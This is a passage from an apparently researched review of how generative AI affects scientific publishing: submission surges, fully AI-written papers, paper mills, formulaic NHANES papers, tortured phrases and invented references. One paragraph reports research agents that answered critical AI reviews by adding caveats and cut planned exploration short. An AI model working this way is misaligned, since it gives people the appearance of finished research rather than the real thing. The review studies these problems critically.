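The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The *Science* paper can compare people who use AI with people who don't, but it covers only early models and analyses only abstracts. Bekkerman and colleagues can measure whether a discipline's average paper has changed, but they cannot tell assisted papers from unassisted ones. The *Science* paper's restriction to abstracts may not matter much, since Bekkerman and colleagues found that AI-favoured words rose by about 130% both in abstracts and in the rest of the paper. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) likewise finds that abstracts are a fair guide in aggregate, though a poor one for single words.

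They also have only three yearly figures from after 2022, so they could have missed a moderate change. In the life sciences, for example, they could not rule out a loss of topic diversity more than a quarter as large as computer science's loss over the whole decade.

Averages also hide bad papers. If 2% of papers were fabrications written in fluent, conventional prose, the average length, vocabulary and range of topics would hardly change. The study is good evidence against a general change in how scientists write and what they write about, but it provides almost no evidence about fraud.

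### Papers written entirely by AI agents

A researcher who uses a chatbot to improve a draft still has to do the research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a way of working in which the researcher supplies the question and the judgement, while AI agents (language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks) search the literature, do the analysis and write the draft. Other systems do everything, including choosing the question.

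The best-known automated research system is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing work, writes and runs the code for its experiments, and drafts a paper from the results. Its early version cost less than $15 per paper, but Feng and Liu note that many of its experiments failed because of coding errors.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested a later version by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two would not have been accepted.

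This was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review, but the workshop was easy to get into. It accepted 70% of all submissions and only one of the team's three. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

Selecting only the best papers an AI system writes makes it hard to know what the system normally produces. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping every paper. Its system ran on 160 graphics processors and wrote 166 papers about AI without human intervention, and volunteers reviewed 140 of them. A few were strong, but many had narrow experiments or flawed methods, and some had integrity problems. Two of the named reviewers had also helped develop the system, so the reviews are not fully independent.

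Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

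The agents did all the engineering, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rated the drafts as not good enough, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both manuscripts also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to desk rejection.

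Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the graders' objections were specific, the AI reviewers raised many of the same ones, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, so the result may soon be out of date.

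It may also not apply to fields where results are easier to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in early August. In the study by Bekkerman and colleagues, whose data stop in 2025, vocabulary changed less in mathematics than in any other discipline. AI can contribute a proof without changing how the paper is worded, so word counts will probably miss more and more of what AI does.

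A serious attempt is still expensive. The two main agents in the NeurIPS test each used $1,000 to $1,300 in model fees, not counting the cost of experiments, and their papers failed. A paper that only has to look like research is far cheaper. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that, at $15 each, anyone could send a conference thousands of plausible manuscripts. An author could generate more than 190 of them for the $2,900 a typical open-access journal charges to publish one article. Hardly any would survive the kind of reading done in the NeurIPS test, but an editor would have to open every one.

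## How far submissions have risen

Most outlets that release figures report rising submissions, but the increases vary greatly. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv doubled in two years, while the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, received fewer manuscripts in 2025 than in 2018.

### arXiv's second doubling

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave these counts on the server's blog to explain a new limit on submissions. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two.

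Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, reports 17,271 submissions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The research institute Data & Society reports 26,000 in September 2025, then a record.

| Period | Monthly submissions at start and end | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 to November 2022 | 9,869 to 17,271 | about 9.5% |
| November 2022 to September 2024 | 17,271 to 20,569 | about 10% |
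| September 2024 to September 2025 | 20,569 to 26,000 | about 26% |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 26,000 to 40,363 | about 55% |

Submissions to arXiv seem to have grown no faster in the 22 months after ChatGPT's release than in the six years before it. The comparison is rough, because it sets a November against a September and submissions vary over the academic year. Submissions surged in 2025 and 2026, as AI agents that can run an analysis as well as write it up came into use. Chatbots that only polish or draft prose apparently raised the total much less.

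The rise continued in October 2026, when arXiv received 42,152 submissions even though it had just limited each person to two a month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that much of the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers. A year earlier, Data & Society reported that one of its interviewees attributed the surge mainly to new submitters rather than long-standing contributors.

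Gault (2026), writing for the technology site 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as blaming "a relatively small proportion of authors" who submit many low-quality papers. Dietterich was explaining who takes up the moderators' time, not who accounts for the growth in submissions. Even an extreme case, such as the academic in *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026), would add only about 25 papers a month to a server that receives 40,000.

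arXiv's counts may also understate the growth. In March 2026 its *Monthly Submissions* page gave a running total of 2,980,812. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had imported from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on the server, so the total apparently leaves out everything that moderators rejected. Rejection rates have climbed sharply since 2023, according to Data & Society. If the September 2026 figure follows the same definition, authors sent in well over 40,363 manuscripts that month.

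### Two mistakes in reading arXiv's figures

Gault also reported that submissions in computer science had sextupled in two years. Avasthi (2026), Torres in *No. 028* (2026), and the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI灌水稿激增* (2026) report the same rise, but only in cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category within computer science.

arXiv's overall growth between September 2024 and September 2026 was too small for its computer science submissions to have risen sixfold. Monthly submissions across all fields rose by about 19,800. A sixfold rise adds five times the starting number, so computer science would have had to start below 4,000 a month, less than a fifth of arXiv's total. It is arXiv's largest field and was already well above that level.

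The other mistake concerned theoretical high-energy physics. The mathematician and blogger Peter Woit noticed that the number of papers in its arXiv category seemed to have roughly doubled around December 2025. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, confirmed the counts behind this, including 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, but found that the search used the date of each paper's latest version. A paper first posted in December 2024 and revised in December 2025 was therefore counted only in the later month, so revisions lowered the counts for earlier months and raised those for recent ones.

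Chang reran the search by original date. The corrected data show steady growth and no dramatic surge, according to a summary by jjgreen on a news aggregator. An apparent jump in revisions remained, which an AI-generated analysis attributed to authors using AI. Fowlie (2026), a physicist, was sceptical and modelled what the chart would look like if authors' behaviour had not changed.

### Conferences

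On 20 September 2026, the AI researcher Denny Zhou posted on X that the machine-learning conference ICLR had received more submissions for 2027 than for all its previous editions combined. The post drew 269,000 views within days. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026, in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*) quotes the claim without confirming it. Zhou gave no count, but earlier figures show how large it would have to be.

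Goldsmith-Pinkham puts ICLR's submissions in 2026 at about 20,000. The 2025 edition received about 11,600, and the 2024 edition just over 7,200. If the 20,000 is the count for the 2026 edition, those three editions total nearly 40,000. ICLR 2027 would have needed about twice as many submissions as the year before to match that total, and more to match all earlier editions combined. Growth at the latest rate, about 70%, would have produced only 34,000. If the 20,000 is the count for the 2027 edition, the claim is false.

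ICLR has also tended to collect abstracts several days before full papers, so a count made on 20 September may include abstracts whose full papers were never submitted. Without an official total, the claim is possible but unproven, and it is not a sound basis for measuring AI's effect on submissions.

The evidence of a doubling is better for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In November 2026, its public list showed 1,665 submissions for the 2027 edition. The programme committee had put the previous two editions at about 800, which almost certainly means 800 each. STOC accepts roughly 200 papers a year, so 800 submissions over two editions would mean it accepted about half of them, far too many for such a selective conference. Submissions therefore doubled in a year, even though a new rule limited each author to five.

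### Journals

Journal submissions accelerated late, as arXiv's did. ScholarOne, software that publishers use to handle manuscripts, recorded 3.86 million submissions in 2025, only 7% more than in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier. Hansen (2026) reports these figures in *The Pressure Point*, from a Frankfurt Book Fair session held by ScholarOne's owner, Silverchair, with the American Physical Society and the publisher Sage. Silverchair sells its services to overstretched publishers, so it has a reason to stress the problem. ScholarOne's totals may also change when journals join or leave.

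Editors reject many of the additional manuscripts without sending them for peer review. Editors using ScholarOne desk-rejected 1.69 manuscripts for every one they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in the latest data.

Submissions to some journals have risen much faster than the average. *Learning, Media and Technology*, an education journal, received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and about 1,300 last year, and its editors expect more than 2,000 in 2026. Belshaw (2026) cites these numbers in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, from an editorial by Ben Williamson and his co-editors. The editors blame language models for much of the trouble, but the journal's subject probably matters too. A researcher who studies how pupils use ChatGPT would naturally send the paper to a journal about learning and technology, whether or not a chatbot helped write it.

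Semafor reported a 42% rise in submissions to *Organization Science*, a management research journal, since ChatGPT's release. Its editors reject most of the additional submissions, many at the initial screening, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). Manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal.

Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". If she is right, the quality of submissions could fall without their number rising much, and a count would not show the decline. Her account is one editor's impression, and she gives no figures on how common the problem is.

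### The evidence from economics

Economists use AI heavily, but the number of papers they write has grown much less than the arXiv total would suggest. Goldsmith-Pinkham estimated that by summer 2026, between 25% and 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing. (Working papers are the field's preprints.)

In June 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham compared growth before and after 2024 in several collections. Most had been growing for years, so he looked for a change in the growth rate instead of attributing every additional paper to AI. He also avoided the mistake with revision dates.

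| Collection | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) | 5% | 9% |

The result for machine learning is surprising, given the sixfold rise in the neighbouring cs.AI category. Authors choose their papers' categories, so some of the growth in cs.AI may be papers that would once have been filed elsewhere. Goldsmith-Pinkham's data also end before the record months of autumn 2026.

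SSRN, the main preprint server for economics and finance, does show a clear acceleration. Goldsmith-Pinkham reconstructed its totals from a few archived web pages and found that growth rose from about 5% a year to about 10%. He considers this his weakest evidence, but it would be a bigger change than the table's figures because these percentages measure growth in the total number of papers. If a server holds 1 million papers, 5% growth adds 50,000 a year and 10% adds 100,000, so on these figures the number of new papers at least doubled.

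The NBER accepts working papers only from its affiliated researchers, so its paper counts are a way to measure whether established economists are writing more. They apparently are, but only slightly. Velikov reports in *Arin Dube Thread* that another economist, Arin Dube, found no rise above the earlier trend in NBER papers or in submissions to top journals. Dube argues that language models can do much of a research assistant's work, but that economists are mainly short of good ideas. People who replied pointed out that capable agents had existed for only about three months, and that the effects might appear first on less selective servers, such as SSRN and arXiv.

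Submissions to American Economic Association (AEA) journals have risen recently. Part of that rise is a recovery from an earlier fall, and submissions to the *American Economic Review* had not returned to their 2018 peak by 2025. Submissions to two other AEA journals, which cover applied economics and economic policy, have grown substantially.

By September, Goldsmith-Pinkham was a little less reassuring. His latest working-paper figures showed substantial but uneven growth, and a horrified friend had just written to him about a batch of 44 new NBER papers. The data he had obtained from economics conferences and journal editors were less dramatic. Economists usually circulate a working paper before submitting it, so a surge may still reach the journals. But his evidence rules out the idea that submissions automatically surge once half of a field's authors use AI.

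### Why the counts differ

Submitting to arXiv is free, but many economics journals charge a submission fee and keep it if they reject the paper. *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) puts the average fee at $112. The AEA charged its members $100 in 2015 and $200 by 2020, and charged non-members $100 more. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that this increase may explain why the AEA's submissions fell, though the pandemic makes it hard to be sure. A $200 fee is small compared with the months of work behind a serious paper, but it is more than 13 times the $15 it cost to produce a paper with an early version of The AI Scientist, so fees discourage mass submission much more than they discourage careful authors.

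Fields also differ in how much there is to study. AI researchers have better tools and many new questions, and each new model gives them something else to test. Submissions to ICLR were already growing rapidly before coding agents existed. Goldsmith-Pinkham points out that economists have gained the tools without gaining as many new questions or the data to answer them. He also thinks economists' habit of presenting and defending their work in person makes it harder to submit a paper they barely understand. He contrasts this with an account of ten desk-rejected ICLR submissions, in which only one group of authors could answer all of an interviewer's questions about their own paper. The ten were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about ICLR as a whole.

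Journal totals include the same manuscript again each time its authors try another journal. Elsevier's Dumon gave an average of 2.6 rejections per article, which means 3.6 submissions for each published paper. If stricter screening raised the number of submissions per published paper to 4.8, total submissions would rise by a third even if no one wrote any more papers. Resubmission probably doesn't explain all of ScholarOne's 33% rise, but higher rejection rates do lead to more submissions. arXiv's count is much less affected, because authors normally post a paper there once and then update it.

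More submissions do not necessarily mean more research. arXiv told submitters that it was seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more salami slicing, which is splitting one study into several papers.

None of these figures measures growth in the published literature. *Organization Science* could receive 42% more manuscripts and still publish the same number of articles if its editors rejected all the extra ones.

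### How much of the rise is due to AI

Boboris writes that AI tools are "helping drive" arXiv's growth, which is reasonable but doesn't estimate how much they contribute. Extending the earlier trend gives a rough estimate. If arXiv had kept growing at its 2016–2024 rate, it would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received about 15,700 more than that, and this excess was nearly two-fifths of the month's total.

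AI used as a research and writing tool probably accounts for much of this excess. But the excess also includes papers by people whom the AI boom drew into the field, who might have written them without a language model. Two-fifths is therefore better read as a high estimate than a central one, although no one can know how fast arXiv would have grown without AI.

The same calculation gives a much smaller result for economics. After two years of growth at 19% instead of 14%, arXiv has about 9% more new economics papers than it would have had at the old rate. For the NBER, the excess is about 8%. Both figures are close to the 7.5% that would result if half of all authors adopted AI and each wrote 15% more.

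These numbers are compatible with the finding that up to half of working papers contain AI writing, because most of those papers would have existed anyway. An author who asks a chatbot to tidy the introduction to a finished study raises the share of papers with AI writing but not the number of papers. If 100 papers appear, 50 of them with AI-written text, and 92 would have appeared without AI, then AI added eight papers, though it helped with 50.

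This also complicates the best evidence from journals. The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that the editors of *Organization Science* found growth in submissions concentrated in papers with AI-writing scores above 15%. Such papers would become more common even if total submissions stayed flat, because existing authors started using chatbots.

But the editors also compared business schools by how strongly they had responded in the past to a ranking that counts faculty publications in 24 journals. The most responsive schools submitted more papers after ChatGPT's release, and their submissions changed more than those of other schools. Existing authors switching to chatbots cannot explain that difference, because that would change how papers read without adding to their number. More likely, language models increased output most where institutions already rewarded researchers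 for the number of papers they published.

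## Paper mills, formula papers and leftover traces of AI

Researchers whose employers count their publications can buy papers from paper mills, which were selling them long before ChatGPT. Producing the text was only part of the mills' business.

### From order to citation

Paper mills sell to people who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) cites a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write theirs, or writing one for someone else. Customers often want a journal listed in Scopus or Web of Science because some employers give credit only for papers in those journals.

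The mill's writers may then produce a manuscript by copying published articles and swapping words for synonyms, or by describing experiments that never took place and illustrating them from a stock of images. Richardson and colleagues found apparent traces of such stocks in 2,213 articles linked by shared images. The linked articles tended to come out in the same years and from the same publishers, as batches from a mill would. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 articles.

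The mill then sells places on the author list, often one at a time. Anna Abalkina and three colleagues collected more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and matched them to published papers. They focused on IEEE, an engineering society that publishes a vast number of conference papers, and identified 1,720 suspect papers from 286 of its less prestigious conferences, according to a press release quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026). At the most affected conference, 23.5% of the papers were suspect.

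Paper mills' customers want certain publication, so the mills benefit from editors who will accept whatever they send. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each article, which let Richardson and colleagues look for editors who had accepted far more bad papers than chance would explain. They flagged 45, or 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Of these 45, 25 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group, spread over four countries, sent most of their own manuscripts to each other. These patterns are harder to explain by carelessness or bad luck.

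Brokers connect mills with journals. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which Richardson and colleagues treat as a broker, guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later stopped indexing a third of its journals that were on ARDA's list in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall, and ARDA replaced them with others. One journal on HIV/AIDS care had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

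Customers can also buy citations. Institut Pasteur's *Les paper mills, review mills et citation mills* (2024) explains that sellers place them through paper mills, which can add them to their own manuscripts, or through "review mills", groups of reviewers who can demand that other authors add them.

Generative AI makes manuscripts much cheaper for paper mills to produce. It can also draft fake reviewers' reports and advertisements, which probably matters less. It does not supply compliant editors, indexed journals or paying customers. A mill that already controls a journal will save on wages but may not sell many more papers. A mill that has to get past honest editors gains more, because it can now word every manuscript differently. Mills could also lose some customers, since a doctor who needs a paper can ask a chatbot for one instead of paying a mill $800.

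### How a small share can grow fast

Richardson and colleagues combined several expert-made lists of suspected paper-mill articles, 32,786 in all, and compared their growth with that of the whole literature.

| Articles per year | Doubling time | Equivalent annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All articles | 15 years | 5% |
| Articles with comments on PubPeer | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 23% |
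| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years | 59% |

The 1% to 3% quoted at the CNRS's Open Science Day is the share of articles that come from paper mills at one moment, so it doesn't conflict with these growth rates. If both rates continue for five years, mill papers will multiply by ten and the literature by 1.26. A 1% share today would then rise to 8%, and a 3% share to 24%. After ten years the 3% share would pass 100%, which is impossible, so growth at this rate cannot last.

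The growth may never have been that fast, since Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could have created a false trend. They also report an expert consensus that most mill papers remain undetected. Even the CNRS's lowest figure implies this, because 1% of 3 million articles a year is 30,000, nearly as many as the whole list of suspected papers.

The lists date from early 2024 or before, so much of this growth must have happened before language models could have had a large effect. The CNRS described paper mills as "now driven by generative artificial intelligence", but Richardson's figures show that the trade was already booming without it.

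Some estimates are far above 3%. A study in the *BMJ*, whose abstract appears in a bulletin of France's Institut national du cancer (2026), applied a detection model to 2.6 million cancer papers and flagged 9.87% of them. The model's accuracy was 0.91, which is too low to treat every flagged paper as fake. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of genuine papers, those errors would make up about half of the 261,245 flags. Fraud also varies widely between fields, so its share could be high in cancer research but low overall. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but up to about 4% a year in some areas of RNA research. Corrections for ordinary errors were about equally common in all these areas, which suggests that closer checking doesn't explain the difference.

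Some publishers give even higher figures, saying that up to one in seven of their submissions probably comes from a mill, but submissions include papers that editors later reject.

### One exposure, one outcome, one template

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year round. The latest round covers over 700 variables, and anyone can download the data with free software packages. A formula paper needs one exposure, such as vitamin D, one outcome, such as depression, and a standard statistical test of whether they are associated. The author can then change the exposure or the outcome and start again.

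*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 341 papers of this kind. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The primary author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers published through 2020 and for 292 of the 316 published from 2021 on.

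Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI and paper mills caused the surge, but they can't establish either from their counts. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to explain an eightfold jump that year. Free software and a template others could copy are more likely causes of the initial rise. Language models may well have helped it continue.

The papers are risky even if nobody invented any data. Researchers usually call a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Imagine that they test 1,000 pairs of exposures and outcomes, of which 50 are really related, and that their test detects 80% of real relationships:

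- Of the 50 real relationships, 40 come out significant.
- Of the 950 unrelated pairs, about 48 come out significant by chance.

That makes 88 results to publish, and more than half are false. If researchers chose their pairs better and 500 of the 1,000 were real, they would get 400 true results and 25 false ones, so only 6% would be false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues more generally that findings are less reliable when researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully.

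Depression gave Suchak and colleagues a real example. They found 28 papers, each linking it to a different measure or habit with hardly any overlap, and none had corrected for the other tests. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one roughly as follows:

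adjusted p = p × 28 × 3.93 / rank

Here 28 is the number of tests, and 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28. The p-value for inflammatory bowel disease, which ranked 13th, rose from 0.002 to 0.017 and stayed below the 0.05 limit. The p-value for muscle mass rose from 0.008 to 0.059, above the limit. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained statistically significant.

The other 15 may still be true, because the correction is strict. But it accounts only for the published tests, so if researchers tried hundreds of other measures and did not report the failures, even some of the 13 may be flukes.

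Choosing which years to analyse gives authors more chances of a significant result. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on one index of inflammation, and ten had left out some of the available years. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used data from 1999 to 2020.

### The same paper again

Some papers even repeat the same pair of exposure and outcome. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that shared a pair with at least one other paper and differed only in details such as the years or age range. They covered only 156 pairs, so 255 were surplus. Redundant papers increased from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the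 same dietary and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

These papers mostly reuse the same participants, so they are less useful than studies repeated with new ones. They can also make a weak finding look well established. Three of the papers linked low vitamin D to depression, but a more careful analysis of NHANES found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis had two.

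Maupin and colleagues also tested how easily someone could make more. They had language models rewrite three published papers in different words, and altered the participants and numbers. Each paper took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found overall similarity of 14% to 26%, with no single source above 5%, the level they took as a warning sign. They did not send the fakes to a journal, so the test doesn't show whether reviewers would have noticed. It also doesn't show that the 411 papers were produced this way.

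The pattern extends beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health data sources and projected their 2014 to 2022 publication trends forward. Nine of the sources had far more papers than expected, with increasingly uniform titles. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these nine sources, 11,577 more than forecast.

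That surplus is half of the nine sources' output but well under 1% of a year's scientific articles. Some of it is probably legitimate, since the UK Biobank, one of the nine, had released new data. Spick and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the papers came from a paper mill or from many individuals using language models separately. The growth in papers using TriNetX, a database of patient records that is also one of the nine, came mainly from the United States, and many of those papers were aimed at conferences.

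### Tortured phrases and forgotten chatbot text

Plagiarism checkers look for matching words. To evade them, a plagiarist can run stolen text through a paraphrasing tool, which replaces words with synonyms even in technical terms. Breast cancer becomes "bosom peril", kidney failure becomes "kidney disappointment", and lactose intolerance becomes "lactose bigotry". Cabanac and his colleagues call these tortured phrases.

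Their tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, searches a database of about 130 million articles for known phrases. In October 2021, its list had 276 phrases and it had found 1,694 papers (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*). The list has since grown to 6,545 entries (Problematic Paper Screener, *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*). A longer list finds more papers, including old ones, so the running total doesn't measure the growth of fraud.

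The most recent totals come from Cyril Labbé, who developed the tool with Cabanac. Some time after August 2025, he told Polytechnique Insights that it had found more than 21,000 papers with tortured phrases and more than 350 that were complete nonsense from automatic text generators. Many came from well-known publishers. The first figure is deliberately strict because the screener shows only papers with at least five tortured phrases or one blatant one, which are 3% of the papers in which it finds any, according to Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*.

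Tortured phrases are usually a sign of older paraphrasing tools rather than chatbots. In *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*, Hautemulle (2022) reported 416 papers from 2018 and more than 1,500 from 2021 that contained at least two tortured phrases, all published before ChatGPT was released.

Chatbots leave other traces, such as "Regenerate Response", the label of a button that authors copied along with the answer. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2025) reports just over 70 papers with such leftovers and calls them "the tip of the tip of the iceberg". These traces are almost useless for estimating how many authors used a chatbot, because anyone who rereads the text will delete them.

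### The rat

The best-known leftover trace of AI is a picture in Guo, Dong and Hao's *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (2024), a review of research on sperm stem cells by three authors from a spine surgery department in Xi'an. The journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* received the paper on 17 November 2023, accepted it after 41 days and published it on 13 February 2024.

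One figure showed a rat with a penis taller than its body. Its labels included "testtomcels" and "dck", as Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* reported. Three more figures were supposed to show complex signalling pathways. Readers complained, and the journal retracted the article three days after publication. The Frontiers Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2024) cited concerns about the AI-generated figures and said the article fell short of the journal's standards of rigour.

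According to *Frontiers社、AIによって生成された図を掲載した論文記事を撤回*, a notice from Japan's National Diet Library, Frontiers then found that one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes, and that the authors had not responded. The journal published the article anyway.

The CNRS lists the rat figure among its cases of misconduct, but it is an odd example of fraud. The authors credited the image generator Midjourney beside the figure, so they met Pique's demand that researchers declare their use of AI. Nothing published about the case connects them to a paper mill. The case is much better evidence that a journal can publish something without anyone in charge looking at it.

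By March 2026 the retracted article by Guo and colleagues had about 500,000 views and 31 citations. Some researchers may well be citing it as a cautionary example.

### Why the traces fade

A paraphrasing tool turns "breast cancer" into "bosom peril" because it replaces words one at a time. A language model will normally write "breast cancer" because the term appears in thousands of papers in its training data. Maupin's three fakes contained no tortured phrases, and Spick and colleagues say that formula papers do not typically contain them. Newer image generators also spell much better than the one that drew the rat.

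Publishers now look for the same signs. Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and IEEE among the tool's users. But a mill whose manuscript is rejected for "kidney disappointment" can fix the phrase and send the paper elsewhere.

The screener's totals may already reflect the change. It listed more than 14,300 papers in July 2023, according to Le Monde (2023), and nearly 19,000 in January 2025, with a threshold of five phrases both times. The total rose by about a third in a year and a half, but would have doubled at the pace Richardson and colleagues found for suspected mill papers. It may be growing more slowly because mills have switched to language models, publishers are stopping more of these papers, or the volunteers have run out of common phrases to add.

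The number of fake papers detected can fall while fraud rises, because the screen may catch a smaller share of them. If mills publish 1,000 fakes in a year and a screen catches 20%, the count is 200. If they later publish 3,000 and the screen catches 5%, the count is 150. Fraud then appears to have fallen by a quarter when it has tripled. Adding phrases to the screen's list has the opposite effect and makes fraud appear to grow more than it has, as the screener's early years illustrate. Counts based on traces are therefore a minimum, and they don't reliably show whether fraud is rising or falling.

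Closer reading would find more, but it takes time. Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that a check is worth making only if its reliability, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the effort it requires. Suppose keeping out a bad paper is worth ten hours of an editor's time. A quick look that is 60% reliable is then worth up to six hours, but only one hour if better fakes cut its reliability to 10%. Checking the raw data might be far more reliable, but the editor will still skip it if it takes two days. The argument is theoretical and assumes that editors weigh effort in this way, but it would explain why journals accepted so many near-identical NHANES papers that a search of earlier titles could have exposed.

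Spick's method avoids the problem of fading traces because it counts all papers based on a data source, however well written they are. But it only measures a surplus of papers. To decide how many of them are fraudulent, someone would still have to examine the data and ask the authors how they did the work.

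## Invented and retracted references

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (the permanent identifier publishers assign to a paper) did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors said that a chatbot had suggested the reference, and that it got into the draft by accident and did not affect the conclusions (Naddaf and Quill, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026). The journal corrected the reference in March.

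An invented reference is easier to prove than machine-written prose, because researchers can check whether the cited paper exists. This lets them count invented references across millions of papers, though their counts differ widely.

### Why language models invent references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the text likely to come next. When someone asks it for a reference, it continues the pattern of references in its training data. It doesn't look anything up unless it has a search tool. The full reference for a famous paper may appear in the training data so often that the most likely text is also correct. On a narrower topic, the model may combine author names, title words and a journal that often occur together but never belonged to one paper.

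Naddaf and Quill examine a fake article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". Its three supposed authors are real and have written together, and the first has published on single-session interventions. The journal is also real, the volume and page numbers are plausible for 2022, and the DOI begins like the journal's real ones. A specialist who saw this reference could easily assume they had missed the article.

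A reference is also correct only if all its parts are. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of six parts right, it would get all six right only 53% of the time. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the others contained errors, so only about 44% were entirely correct. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they produced across 40 research fields. These rates are for model output that no author has checked.

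Academic search tools can prevent most invented references. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, explains that these tools first retrieve real papers and label each one. The model cites the labels in its answer, and ordinary software then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved paper. Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A checker flagged seven references as suspicious, but all seven referred to real papers and only had faulty details.

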